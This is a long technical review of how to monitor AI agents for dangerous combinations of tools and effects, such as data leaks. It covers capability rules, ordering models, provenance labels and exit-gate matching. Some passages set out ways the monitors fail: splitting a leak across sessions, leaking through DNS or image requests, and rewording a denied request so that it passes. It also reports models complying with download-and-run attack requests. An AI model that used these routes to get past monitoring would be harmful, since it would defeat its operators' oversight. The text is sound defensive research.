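These rules apply to an agent's capabilities as a whole because checking each part separately isn't enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a simple model. An agent starts with a set of capabilities, and dependencies specify which capabilities together make another one available. The closure of a set is everything the agent can reach by applying these dependencies repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

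Suppose one agent can read the customer database and another can send external email. The only dependency is that the two capabilities together make a leak possible, and a leak is forbidden:

closure of {read} = {read}

closure of {email} = {email}

closure of {read, email} = {read, email, leak}

The two agents are unsafe together even though each is safe alone. This couldn't happen if every dependency had just one precondition, because any path to a leak would then start from a single capability, and the agent with that capability could reach the leak alone.

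Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades, but aims to state the observation precisely for AI agents. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks included a step with several joint preconditions. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like the one in the paper's travel example, where an agent needs both a price and visa clearance to book a flight.

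In the model, adding capabilities to an unsafe set never makes it safe, so an operator can write rules by listing only the minimal unsafe sets, meaning those that become safe if any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include every capability in at least one of these sets.

This list may be very long. If a leak takes ten steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. One can check whether a given set is minimal by computing the closure of the full set and then the closure without each member in turn. The algorithm in Spera's paper computes each closure in linear time, so the paper's claim that this check is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast method, appears to be a mistake.

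Spera's model also cannot represent controls that make an agent safer, because in it an extra capability can only add risk. For example, a database read combined with an external email might be acceptable only with human approval. A conjunction rule with exceptions is therefore more flexible.

### How often skills form a forbidden combination

Spera's proof doesn't show how common such combinations are. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this for the skills that users install to extend an agent. Their framework, SkillReact, treats all of a user's installed skills as one set of capabilities.

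The researchers tried to download 5,128 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. A scanner searched each skill's instructions and code for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. Of these skills, 869 individually matched at least one of ten forbidden patterns, and the other 651 passed.

Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of them (22.25%), the combined capabilities matched at least one forbidden pattern. The researchers then checked 20 matches for each pattern.

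| Pattern | Capabilities required together | Pairs flagged | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | File read, outgoing network | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Environment exfiltration | Environment read, outgoing network | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Credential theft | Credential access, outgoing network | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Lethal trifecta | Credential access, file read, outgoing network | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
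| System reconnaissance | System information, outgoing network | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
| Privilege escalation | Environment read, starting programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
| Persistent backdoor | File write, starting programs | 1,022 | 5 of 20 |
| Dropper | Outgoing network, file write, starting programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |
| Lateral movement | Credential access, outgoing network, starting programs | 779 | 2 of 20 |
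| Reverse shell | Incoming network, starting programs | 56 | 1 of 20 |

A pair can match several patterns, so the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 hits. Each of the three patterns that combine three capabilities contains a shorter pattern, so these three don't flag any extra pairs. Unlike Willison's "lethal trifecta", SkillReact's leaves out exposure to untrusted content.

When patterns are weighted by how common they are, an estimated 18.2% of the hits were real (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%), or about 14,356 hits. Each risky pair has at least one real hit, so by this estimate no more than 6.8% of all pairs are risky. Wang, Qian and colleagues estimate 4.05%, assuming that a pair's hits are either all real or all false. Both figures are far below the 22.25% of pairs that the scanner flagged.

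Data exfiltration, the most common pattern, has a large influence on the estimate because it accounts for about 43% of all hits. Only 2 of its 20 sampled hits were real, and one more real hit in that sample would have raised the overall estimate from 18.2% to about 20.3%.

The scanner's labels are a major source of false hits. It searches descriptions as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" can count as evidence of credential access. The researchers compared its labels on 50 skills with those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The most common pattern needs both outgoing network access, which scored 0.50, and file reading, which scored 0.03.

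The audit has its own weaknesses. Two language models judged each of the 200 hits, and one person reviewed the hits after seeing both verdicts. The models agreed on 159 hits, and the reviewer did not overrule them on any of these. The models may have been right, but their verdicts may also have influenced the reviewer. No second person repeated the audit.

SkillReact's results also apply mainly to people who already screen individual skills. More than half of the skills failed when inspected individually, so about 92% of random sets of three skills would include at least one that failed.

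### Whether the combination causes the behaviour

Wang, Qian and colleagues next tested whether models would carry out an attack that matched one of the flagged combinations. They chose 13 pairs that all include the same popular notes skill and match the dropper pattern, in which an agent downloads a program and runs it. When they asked for this directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the file in 36 of them. In a later test with nine trials per model, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

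To find out whether the skills caused this behaviour, the researchers ran a control with six other models, keeping the request the same and changing only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the dropper pair. So the dropper pair did not make them more likely to comply. The control was limited because it didn't include Haiku and because the models had no tools, so the researchers could judge only their replies.

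The result isn't very surprising, because the request already described the whole attack. In the tests with Claude models, the agent also had a command shell, which can download and run a file without using a skill. A check that covers only skills may therefore miss what the agent can already do.

Combinations may matter more when one skill supplies something the other needs. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested pairs in which one skill finds a target and the other acts on it. With a neutral request, harm occurred in 33.6% of trials on average across nine models, compared with at most 1.4% with either skill alone. The rate with both skills ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

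SkillReact's 22.25% and 18.2% measure capabilities, meaning which skills could be dangerous together if a user installed them. They don't measure how often an agent does something dangerous. A rule about capabilities would flag all 10,000 of the company's past sessions, while a rule about observed effects would flag 18.

Capability rules are better suited to decisions made before an agent runs. Wang, Qian and colleagues propose a check that runs when a user installs a new skill. The check blocks the installation if the skill completes a critical pattern, warns the user if it completes a less serious one, and otherwise allows it. It ignores patterns that the installed skills already match. This avoids repeated warnings, but a user who has accepted a dangerous combination once won't be warned about that pattern again.

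### Permission rules on Android

*On lightweight mobile phone application certification* (2009) introduced a similar check for Android apps. Kirin, a system by William Enck and colleagues, compared the permissions an app requested with written rules and refused to install the app if it broke one.

*When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020) lists nine rules. One forbids an app to combine access to the phone's state, audio recording and the internet, which would let it notice a call, record it and upload the recording. Another covers precise location, internet access and notification when the phone starts, which together would allow an app to track the phone's owner. One rule forbids a single debugging permission rather than a combination.

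Such rules take little code to implement. *Android Security Framework* (2014) describes a new version of Kirin that took only 246 lines. But the rules can also match legitimate apps. For example, an internet calling app might need access to audio, the network, and the phone's state so that it can pause when an ordinary call arrives.

*Andro-profiler* (2016) criticises Kirin because developers often request permissions that their apps don't need, which makes the rules less accurate. An AI agent with unnecessary tools poses the same problem for a capability rule. A rule about effects avoids this problem because an unused tool produces no effects, but such a rule can't stop a harmful installation in advance. Other researchers have used statistics to score rare combinations of Android permissions instead of writing rules by hand.

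### Separation of duties

Accountants have used conjunction rules for much longer. Under separation of duties, no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. For example, an employee who adds a supplier to the company's records should not also approve payments to that supplier, because she could invent a supplier and pay herself.

An organisation can enforce separation of duties through capabilities, by never giving one person permission both to add suppliers and to approve payments. It can also enforce it through effects, by letting managers do either job but not both for the same supplier. The second approach is more flexible because a manager can still approve payments to suppliers that a colleague added. It checks each transaction rather than a whole session, so it allows a lot of legitimate work that a session-wide rule would block.

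The company could apply the same idea by using separate agents for refunds and newsletters, and letting only the refund agent read the customer database and only the newsletter agent send external email. No session could then contain both effects. But if the refund agent saves customer data to a shared folder and the newsletter agent emails it, the combination in Spera's example occurs across two sessions, and a rule that checks each session separately would miss it.

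Separation of duties also depends on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake or commit fraud together. Two agents may run on the same model and read the same malicious document, so a second agent is a weaker check than a second person would be. Requiring a person to approve the email would preserve more of the safeguard.

### When a rule is worth writing

The strongest reason to write a rule is that some combinations are too dangerous for the company to wait until it has data on them. For example, a rule can flag the first session in which the company's agent both creates an administrator account and deletes an audit log, even if the agent has never done either before. The ratio score can't flag that session because each effect is too rare.

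A rule can also catch harmful behavior that is routine. A joint baseline would learn the DNS leak in Zhang and colleagues' maintenance example as normal, but a rule against combining a credential read with a DNS change would fire every time, and the reason for the alert would be clear.

But the rule's author would have had to recognise a DNS change as a way to send data out. Willison points out that an agent can leak data through almost any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that a user clicks. With dozens of monitored effects, nobody is likely to think of every dangerous pair or triple. A joint baseline can flag an unforeseen combination if the combination is rare and its parts are common enough.

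Rules also don't adapt when legitimate work changes. Suppose the company adds a third job in which the agent looks up orders and emails customers about delivery delays. These sessions would all trigger the original rule, perhaps hundreds of times a month, whereas a task-conditioned baseline could learn that the combination is normal for this job. The rule's author could add an exception for delivery emails, but it should require that each message goes to the customer whose order the agent looked up. A blanket exception for the new job would also let through a session that sent a customer's details to someone else.

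## Order, time window and data flow between effects

An exception for delivery emails depends on whose data each message contains and who receives it. An effect record includes neither, and it also leaves out the order of events. Consider three sessions of the invented company's agent:

- Bounce check: the agent sends a newsletter, then opens the customer database to look up an address that bounced.
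- Courier question: the agent looks up a customer's order, then emails a courier to ask about its opening hours. The message contains nothing from the database.
- Leak: the agent reads customer rows and emails them to a stranger.

All three sessions have the same effect record, which contains a database read and an external email. A joint baseline gives each 9.1 bits of surprise, and a plain conjunction rule flags all three. A monitor needs information beyond this record to tell them apart.

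| What the monitor knows | Bounce check | Courier question | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which effects occurred | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Which effect came first | Passed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Which data each email contains | Passed | Passed | Flagged |

### Choosing the unit

The order of effects helps only when the monitor examines those effects together, and a leak can be split across sessions. The monitor could examine one session at a time, a fixed time window, all the work of one agent or user account, or the combined work of several cooperating agents.

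A narrow unit misses combinations spread across several units, while a wide one makes innocent combinations common. Suppose the company groups its 100 daily sessions into windows of k consecutive sessions, and refund and newsletter jobs arrive in random order. The share of windows with both effects is:

1 − 2 × 0.549ᵏ + 0.0998ᵏ

Here 0.549 is the share of sessions without a database read, which is also the share without an external email, and 0.0998 is the share with neither. The last column of the table shows how often a leak would fall within one window if the agent read the data in one session and emailed it in the next.

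| Sessions per window | Windows with both effects | Alerts per day from ordinary work | Split leak falls in one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 18 | 80% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 10 | 90% |

The joint baseline becomes nearly useless even when each window covers only two sessions. The combination's surprise falls from 9.1 bits to 1.3, and its ratio score rises from 0.009 to 0.83. Wider windows produce fewer alerts only because there are fewer windows. With ten sessions per window, almost every window raises an alert.

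Using the whole agent as the unit would be even worse, because the company's agent does both jobs every day. A user account is a better unit for detecting an employee who spreads a request over several sessions, a case Zhang and colleagues include in their threat model. But if many automated jobs share an account, their unrelated effects will appear together. Using a group of cooperating agents as the unit has the same problem, although it may be necessary if a refund agent can pass data to a newsletter agent.

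A more selective monitor joins two sessions only if something connects them, such as a file the agent wrote in one and opened in the other. If 2% of the company's 50 daily newsletter sessions open a file from a refund session, the monitor has one pair to examine each day. It can catch a leak through a saved file even if the sessions are weeks apart, but it would miss data that moved through a system it doesn't log.

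### Learning the normal order of tool calls

A joint baseline can include order by counting ordered pairs, which for 20 effects means 380 pairs instead of 190. But an unusual order is not necessarily a dangerous one. In the company's 18 past sessions with both the database read and an external email, the email came after the read in 12 and before it in 6. Sending the email first is harmless but rarer, so it has a surprise of 10.7 bits, compared with 9.7 for the order that a leak requires.

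*TraceAegis* models longer sequences. It uses gateway logs of normal tool calls to arrange an agent's tools in levels. One of its test agents, which helps patients choose a hospital department, looks up symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments and then fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may need checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can fetch them in either order.

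The algorithm first assigns each tool a level based on its earliest position in any normal trace. It then lowers levels where necessary until they are consistent across all traces. Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level, so the algorithm treats them as independent and splits the trace into two units:

keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics

keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

This reduces how much the detector has to learn. With 18 departments, there are 306 ordered pairs of different departments but only 18 such units.

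A language model then writes a rule for each unit, using the inputs and outputs of the unit's tool calls as conditions. It merges the rules of units with the same sequence of tools. For example, the merged rule might allow either knee pain or arm pain to lead to orthopaedics. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis first checks that each of its units has occurred before. If so, a language model compares the trace's details with the conditions in the rules.

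The researchers tested this on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. Besides the normal traces, they created 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had a new sequence of tool calls. The others had a familiar sequence but the wrong content; in one example, the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. DeepSeek-V3 judging the traces alone scored 0.850 and 0.842. On the purchasing traces, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences with each of five language models, but it caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model.

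The hierarchy contributed more than the conditions. For the hospital agent, removing the hierarchy reduced the F1 score from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the conditions reduced it to 0.908.

The precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that each test set contained about 300 normal traces. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis flagged about 10 of them for the hospital agent and 21 for the purchasing agent, which gives false alarm rates of 3.3% and 7%. At similar rates, the invented company would get three to seven false alarms a day from its 100 daily sessions.

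In a separate exercise, a technology company planted 140 abnormal sequences in the work of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of them, including one in which the agent wrote its report before running the final check. The researchers call this 94.3% "accuracy", but it is a detection rate, and they give no false alarm rate for the exercise.

Order is informative for both benchmark agents because each follows a fixed workflow, but an agent with several jobs is harder to model this way. Suppose the invented company's refund sessions begin with the database read and its newsletter sessions begin with the external email. Both tools would be on the first level, so the published algorithm would split a session with a read and an email into two units, each of which has occurred thousands of times. The check on order would then miss the leak, and only the check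 on content could catch it.

A separate hierarchy for refunds would help, since external email is rare in refund sessions. However, TraceAegis checks whether a unit has occurred before, not how often. If its training data included even one of the ten past refund sessions with an external email, it would treat the order in that session as normal.

### Comparing each step with successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a different kind of reference for detecting silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but produces no error. Their main test used 660 runs of a customer service agent for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Only 64 of the runs succeeded.

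Their detector doesn't use the order of tool calls. It uses the activations inside the agent's model, which are the numbers the model computes just before each action. For every activation, the detector learns the mean and standard deviation from successful runs. It then scores a new step by its typical distance from those means:

z = √(average of ((h − m)/s)²)

Here h is the activation in the new step, m is its mean and s is its standard deviation. The average is over all 4,096 activations. A run's score is the score of its most unusual step.

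This is a per-dimension baseline because the formula does not account for correlations between activations. Hotelling's T-squared needs an invertible covariance matrix, which would require more than 4,096 past steps, so the 64 successful runs would have to average more than 64 steps each.

The detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.787, with a 95% interval from 0.708 to 0.857. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716. Naagarajan and Streif also built a graph of the tool-to-tool transitions in successful runs. Scoring each new run by its share of unfamiliar transitions and its rate of repeated calls to the same tool gave 0.619.

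The poor result for transitions is weak evidence about whether they can help detect leaks. In most of the test's failures, the agent gave up early, often by handing the customer to a human, which need not create an unusual sequence. An agent that leaks data has to take an extra step, so the order of its calls may be more informative.

Scoring a run took 0.35 to 1.14 milliseconds on one processor core. But the detector needs access to the model's activations, which companies using a model through a web service usually don't have. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. For a version that also used tool errors and the text of the run, Naagarajan and Streif estimate that at a false alarm rate of 10%, only 25% of alerts would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

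### Following the data

Neither order nor internal activations show whether an email contains customer rows. A data-flow monitor tries to find out by attaching provenance labels, marks that follow data and record where it came from. In the company's case, this takes three steps:

1. When the database tool returns customer rows, the monitor labels them as customer data.
2. If the agent saves the rows to a file, the file gets the same label. If a script merges that file with a supplier's price list, the result gets the labels of both.
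3. When the agent asks to send an email, the monitor compares the labels on the message and its attachments with the recipient. It holds the message if it contains customer data and the address is outside the company.

Labels can also mark untrusted content. The monitor could then block an email whose recipient came from a web page, even if the message contains nothing private.

Even with perfect labels, the monitor could not judge every case, because an external email can legitimately contain customer data. In nine of the company's 12 past sessions where an external email followed a database read, the agent wrote to a customer about her own refund or updated the mailing service's list. The monitor therefore needs labels that identify the customer, and a rule that lets her data go to her or to an approved service but not to a stranger.

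### Analysing possible flows before the agent runs

Toxic flow analysis looks for dangerous paths before any data moves. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, released a preview of the method in its scanner for agent tools. The method builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool with its level of trust, the sensitivity of its data and whether it could send data out, then scores sequences that would break a security rule, including those that form the lethal trifecta.

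For the company, the graph would contain a path from customer messages through the database to external email. The graph shows how the tools connect as well as what they can do, but the path, like the capabilities behind it, exists in every session. The monitor would therefore need to add information about what happened in each session to distinguish the courier question from the leak.

Invariant Labs says toxic flow analysis can also use data from running agents, but its announcement contains no detection rate, false alarm rate or running time. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) called the method promising but still in its early stages.

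### One label for the whole session

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor checks both the tools available to an agent and the data the agent actually touches. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which every tool has a written policy. The policy specifies, among other things, how sensitive the tool's data may be (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether the tool can send data outside.

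Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the requested tools and applies the strictest requirement for each. Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the rules. If the policies conflict, the session can't start.

During a session, the system keeps a single label for everything the agent has read. If the label is "internal" and the agent opens a confidential document, the label becomes "confidential" and can't go down again. A document or database record may also carry a ban on external transmission, which applies for the rest of the session once the agent reads it. If the agent later tries to send anything out, the system blocks the call and ends the session.

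Schneider and colleagues applied the first stage to 16 policies covering 32 tools. In the default mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. The other mode allows tools with different clearances to work together but still stops sensitive data from leaving.

| Combinations of policies | Blocked in default mode | Blocked in mixed-clearance mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
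| 560 triples | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures are the share of possible combinations the system rejects, not the share of attacks it catches. They depend on how the researchers wrote the 16 policies. The test did not measure how many useful tasks an agent could still complete.

The email policy conflicted with all 15 of the others in both modes, so an agent could not combine email with even a public web tool. Under the published rules, a session with only the email tool would also fail, because the email policy allows internal data in the session but forbids sending out anything more sensitive than public data. The company would have to rewrite this policy before its agent could email even public content.

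Schneider and colleagues demonstrated the second stage with three example sessions and did not report its speed. In one, the agent reads public documents and is allowed to post a summary to the chat service Slack. In another, it reads salary data, and the system blocks a later upload to the cloud. But under the policies in the researchers' catalogue, the first stage should have rejected both sessions, because each combines a tool cleared for confidential data with one that sends data out. The examples illustrate the running label well, but they don't show how often it would add protection once the first stage is in place.

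A running label used alone would allow the bounce check, because the agent sends that email before reading any customer data. It would block both the courier question and the leak. If all database results carried the label, the monitor would flag the same 12 past sessions as the company's simple rule, which flags any external email sent after a database read. A single label for a session adds information about how sensitive the data was, but not about whether a particular email contains it.

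### Matching content at the exit

AGATE, the gate that Zhang and colleagues built, checks outgoing text for the data itself. When an agent reads a file, a web page or a tool result, AGATE records the source and stores fingerprints of short pieces of the text. When the agent tries to send something out, AGATE compares the outgoing text with the stored fingerprints and file paths. If it finds a match, the operator's policy determines whether the text may go to that destination.

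AGATE also checks who authorised the action. An operator can permit a tool in advance, or a person can approve one exact request. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses, and changing the recipient requires a new approval. Approval text in a document has no effect. AGATE still checks the data in a message even when the mail tool is permitted.

By checking for matching fingerprints on the customer rows, AGATE could allow the courier question and stop the leak. However, the fingerprints may no longer match if the agent rewrites the data, and they also match when the agent copies data legitimately.

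Zhang and colleagues observed both problems. In a test with a simulated mailbox, AGATE denied a request to delete messages permanently, then allowed it after the agent rewrote the request's details. AGATE also denied at least one request in each of six of the 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five came from legitimate reuse of content, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly followed the configured rule.

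The researchers didn't measure task completion, so the denials don't show that all six tasks failed. In a separate fix, they stopped AGATE from scanning the agent's descriptions of its commands and checked only the fields that transmit data. This removed four false denials triggered by descriptions that repeated text from a file.

Evidence that AGATE stops harmful actions is limited. It was tested in 12 scenarios with business tools on two platforms, one where it could block requests and one where it could only record them. The agent called the expected tool with the expected recipient in two scenarios on the first platform and in all 12 on the second. One of the two calls on the first platform was legitimate. The platforms also differed in other ways, including that only one received an instruction containing the scenario's content, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of blocking.

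The version of AGATE in these tests stored at most 20,000 text fingerprints, with up to 512 from one input, so about 39 long inputs could fill the store. After that, it dropped the oldest fingerprints first and could therefore lose track of data that the agent had read early in a long session.

AGATE makes its decisions with fixed rules, without calling a language model, which should keep its overhead low. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed past activity by replaying 5,033 stored events in 0.24 seconds, but they did not measure how long an agent waits for a decision.

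### When every later output carries the label

Labeling data is straightforward when an ordinary program copies a file, because the monitor can see which data went where. A language model combines all the text it receives, called its context, to produce each output. Once customer rows are in that context, the monitor can't easily tell whether a later email depends on them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a monitor currently has to assume that the output carries every label on the input:

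labels of output = labels of input 1 ∪ labels of input 2 ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means the output gets all the labels in either set. When the agent asks the courier about opening hours, its message therefore counts as customer data. If the courier's reply quotes the message, the reply may get the label too. Researchers call this gradual spread "label creep".

Omitting a label because the output contains no copied text would be risky, since the agent might paraphrase a customer's complaint or choose a recipient based on her medical history. *GIF* (2026) notes that any piece of text in a model's context may weakly affect any later piece. Proving that no information has flowed would therefore either be too cautious a requirement or require too much computation.

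*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared its tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, an earlier information-flow system for agents. In 140 test cases where data did not flow to the output, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. In 40 cases where data affected what the agent did without necessarily appearing in the output, FIDES caught 17 and NeuroTaint caught 37.

NeuroTaint did much worse on 14 harmless cases with several sources on overlapping topics. It flagged all 14, while FIDES flagged nine. Similar text from different sources could be a common problem for the company, since its newsletters and customer records may mention the same products.

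Another approach is to estimate which inputs contributed to each tool call and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) reports that this removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Almost all the attack cases kept their labels. The remaining misses matter more than the extra labels, because a missing label could allow private data to leak.

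A monitor can also make the final check with a second language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FLOWSEAL, which marks all records in a private data store from the start. Before the agent releases an output, a separate model call compares it with the relevant records. This call doesn't include the rest of the conversation, so it is less exposed to any misleading instructions in it. This check can recognise a paraphrase that simple text matching would miss, but it requires an extra model call and can still make mistakes.

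The company could reduce label creep by giving fewer parts of its system access to customer data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested different arrangements of agents and tools in a simulator. System size and tool allocation substantially affected how labels spread, but no design choice could fully prevent the loss of usefulness. The paper concludes that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove labels.

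For example, a small fixed program could read the customer database and return only the number of refunds that failed that day. The company could decide in advance that this number is safe to share and remove its customer label. An agent that received only the number, not the rows behind it, could then email the courier without carrying over the database's customer label.

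## Tests that compare the two kinds of baseline

A joint baseline needs more data than a per-dimension one and is harder to explain, so it is worth using only if it catches anomalies the per-dimension one misses. It does in the invented company's records, but a made-up example can't show how often real anomalies consist of ordinary values in an unusual combination. An ideal test would give both baselines the same records and the same normal sessions, so that they differ only in whether they model relations between dimensions. Published tests come close to this to varying degrees.

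### Intrusions in audit logs

The most direct comparison, and one of the oldest, is *Multivariate Statistical Analysis of Audit Trails for Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (2002). Ye and colleagues ran Hotelling's T-squared and the chi-squared distance on audit logs from Solaris, a Unix operating system. Only T-squared takes correlations between variables into account.

In a small set of logs, where individual events were scored, the chi-squared distance detected 75% of the intrusive events with no false alarms, and T-squared detected 16%. Allowing a false alarm rate of 2% raised T-squared's detection rate to 38%. In a larger set, where whole sessions were scored, T-squared detected 95% of the intrusion sessions with no false alarms (the abstract gives 92%), and the chi-squared distance detected 60%. The chi-squared distance did slightly better than T-squared at false alarm rates above 5%.

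Ye and colleagues' explanation is that intrusions mostly shift means. A program that guesses passwords, for example, produces far more failed logins than a person does, and a detector can flag this without modelling how failed logins relate to other measurements. If so, modelling correlations adds little, and the simpler distance is good enough.

This fits the small set but not the large one, where T-squared caught 35 percentage points more of the intrusions when neither method raised a false alarm. The comparison without false alarms also matters more in practice, because the chi-squared distance catches more intrusions only when the false alarm rate exceeds 5%. At 5%, the invented company, which runs 100 sessions a day, would have to review about five harmless sessions daily.

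Still, the 35-point gap is less reliable than it looks, because the thresholds were chosen using the test data. To get no false alarms, a threshold has to sit just above the highest-scoring normal session, so one odd session can decide the result. The chi-squared distance went from far behind to slightly ahead as the false alarm rate rose a little above 5%, which suggests that a few normal sessions with very large distances had pushed up its threshold for zero false alarms. With different logs, this might have happened to T-squared instead. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing new sessions, so they couldn't count on either figure.

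T-squared's poor result on the small set may be partly due to a lack of data. With too little data, T-squared gives ordinary records high scores, which raises any threshold that avoids false alarms. Scoring single events also makes the test harder, since many events within an intrusion are harmless by themselves. When Ye and colleagues judged the small set by session, T-squared detected every intrusion without a false alarm.

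The comparison doesn't fully isolate the value of correlations either. T-squared scales each deviation by the variance of past values, while the chi-squared distance divides by their mean, so some of the difference in results may come from the scaling. A cleaner test would run T-squared twice, once as usual and once with every correlation set to zero, as SRI did with its own score in 1992.

Finally, the data were simulated and are more than 20 years old. Simulated users may be more regular than real ones, which would make their correlations easier to learn. The experiment shows that a per-dimension baseline can catch many intrusions, but because of these limitations it does not establish that relations between events are unimportant.

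### Malicious Android apps

Android permissions provide a larger test, with yes/no dimensions like those in an effect record. Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012), in *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, collected 157,856 apps from Google's app store and obtained 378 known malicious apps. They wanted a risk score based only on the permissions each app requested that would be high for malware.

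Many of the store's apps were near-copies, such as a developer's series of wallpaper apps. The researchers merged apps that had the same developer and the same permissions, which left 71,331. (An operator might do something similar with an agent's scheduled jobs, since a job that runs every five minutes could otherwise dominate the baseline.) They trained each model on nine tenths of these apps, which they assumed were mostly benign, and ranked the remaining tenth together with the malware. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

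Their simplest model, naive Bayes, treats permissions as independent, so its score is the summed surprise. A second version raises the surprise of 26 permissions that the researchers considered critical. It estimates their frequency as if the training data also contained imaginary apps that did not request them, with as many imaginary apps as real ones for 17 of the permissions and twice as many for the nine riskiest. This divides the estimated frequency by about two for the 17 and about three for the nine. If 2% of apps request one of the nine, for example, its surprise rises from 5.6 bits to 7.2.

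The joint models were mixture models with several hidden classes of apps. A hierarchical version shared these classes across the store's categories but gave each category its own proportions of them. The simple mixture worked best with 5 hidden classes and the hierarchical one with 80.

All the models had a ROC-AUC above 0.94. Naive Bayes and the simple mixture scored almost the same. The hierarchical mixture scored highest, but still below 0.955, so modelling combinations improved the score by less than 0.015. Even this may overstate the gain, because Peng and colleagues chose the number of hidden classes using results on the same malware.

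The gain was probably small because much of the malware had unusual single values. Of the malicious apps, 59.8% asked to read text messages, compared with 2.3% of the store's apps, and that request alone carries 5.4 bits of surprise. The malicious apps also tended to request more permissions in total, which raises a summed score whether or not the combination is unusual. Ye and colleagues proposed this pattern for intrusions.

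The experiment also included older methods that look at combinations more narrowly. Kirin's nine written rules caught about 39% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 4%. Another score was based on rare pairs of critical permissions. Both did clearly worse than naive Bayes. Considering pairs doesn't by itself make a method better, especially if the method ignores most of the other information in the record.

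### Why the researchers preferred the simpler model

Although the hierarchical mixture had the highest ROC-AUC, Peng and colleagues recommended naive Bayes with the extra weight on critical permissions. Its ROC-AUC was nearly as high, and its scores were easier to understand. The weighting also makes it harder for malware to evade detection by dropping rare permissions it doesn't need, since it will probably still need some of the critical ones.

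Their other reason was that removing a permission should always lower an app's risk score, so that developers have an incentive to ask for less. Naive Bayes has this property if fewer than half of all apps request each permission. Internet access was the only exception, and leaving it out solved the problem. The mixtures don't have it. Suppose one hidden class consists of photo apps, most of which request the camera. An app that otherwise resembles them but doesn't request the camera is then more surprising than one that does. In practice, the hierarchical mixture gave low risk scores to some apps with many permissions.

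This requirement makes sense for a score that people see when they choose an app, but it would be a defect in a monitor for agents. If removing an effect could only lower the score, a refund without a policy check would score as safer than a normal refund.

The Android experiment is a fairly clean test of joint baselines because every model used the same permissions and learned from the same apps, although the mixtures also learned from the apps' categories. The bigger problem is that the result is hard to apply to agents, because permissions are capabilities, like the ones SkillReact checks, rather than effects. The test also provides little evidence about malware with an ordinary set of permissions, because so few of its 378 examples seem to have had one.

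### Anomalies made from ordinary values

A benchmark can create anomalies in which only the relations are wrong. The method comes from *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020), and Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, used it in a comparison of 30 detection algorithms. They call the results dependency anomalies and generate them in four steps:

1. Take the normal records from a real dataset and discard its own anomalies.
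2. Estimate the distribution of each dimension separately, then fit a vine copula, which describes the relations among all the dimensions by combining many simple relations between pairs.
3. Generate new normal records from the complete model.
4. Generate anomalies from the same separate distributions, but with the copula set to independence.

The mathematics is simple once the model has been split in this way:

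density of a record = f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂) × … × f_d(x_d) × c

Each f is the density of one dimension, and c is the density of the copula. For anomalies, c is always 1. For normal records, c is the joint density divided by the product of the separate densities, so it is the continuous equivalent of the ratio score. A perfect detector for these anomalies would rank all records by the normal-record c alone, lowest first, and ignore how rare their individual values are.

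We can apply the same idea to the invented company by keeping the two marginal frequencies and making the effects independent:

| Effects in the session | Normal sessions | Dependency anomalies |
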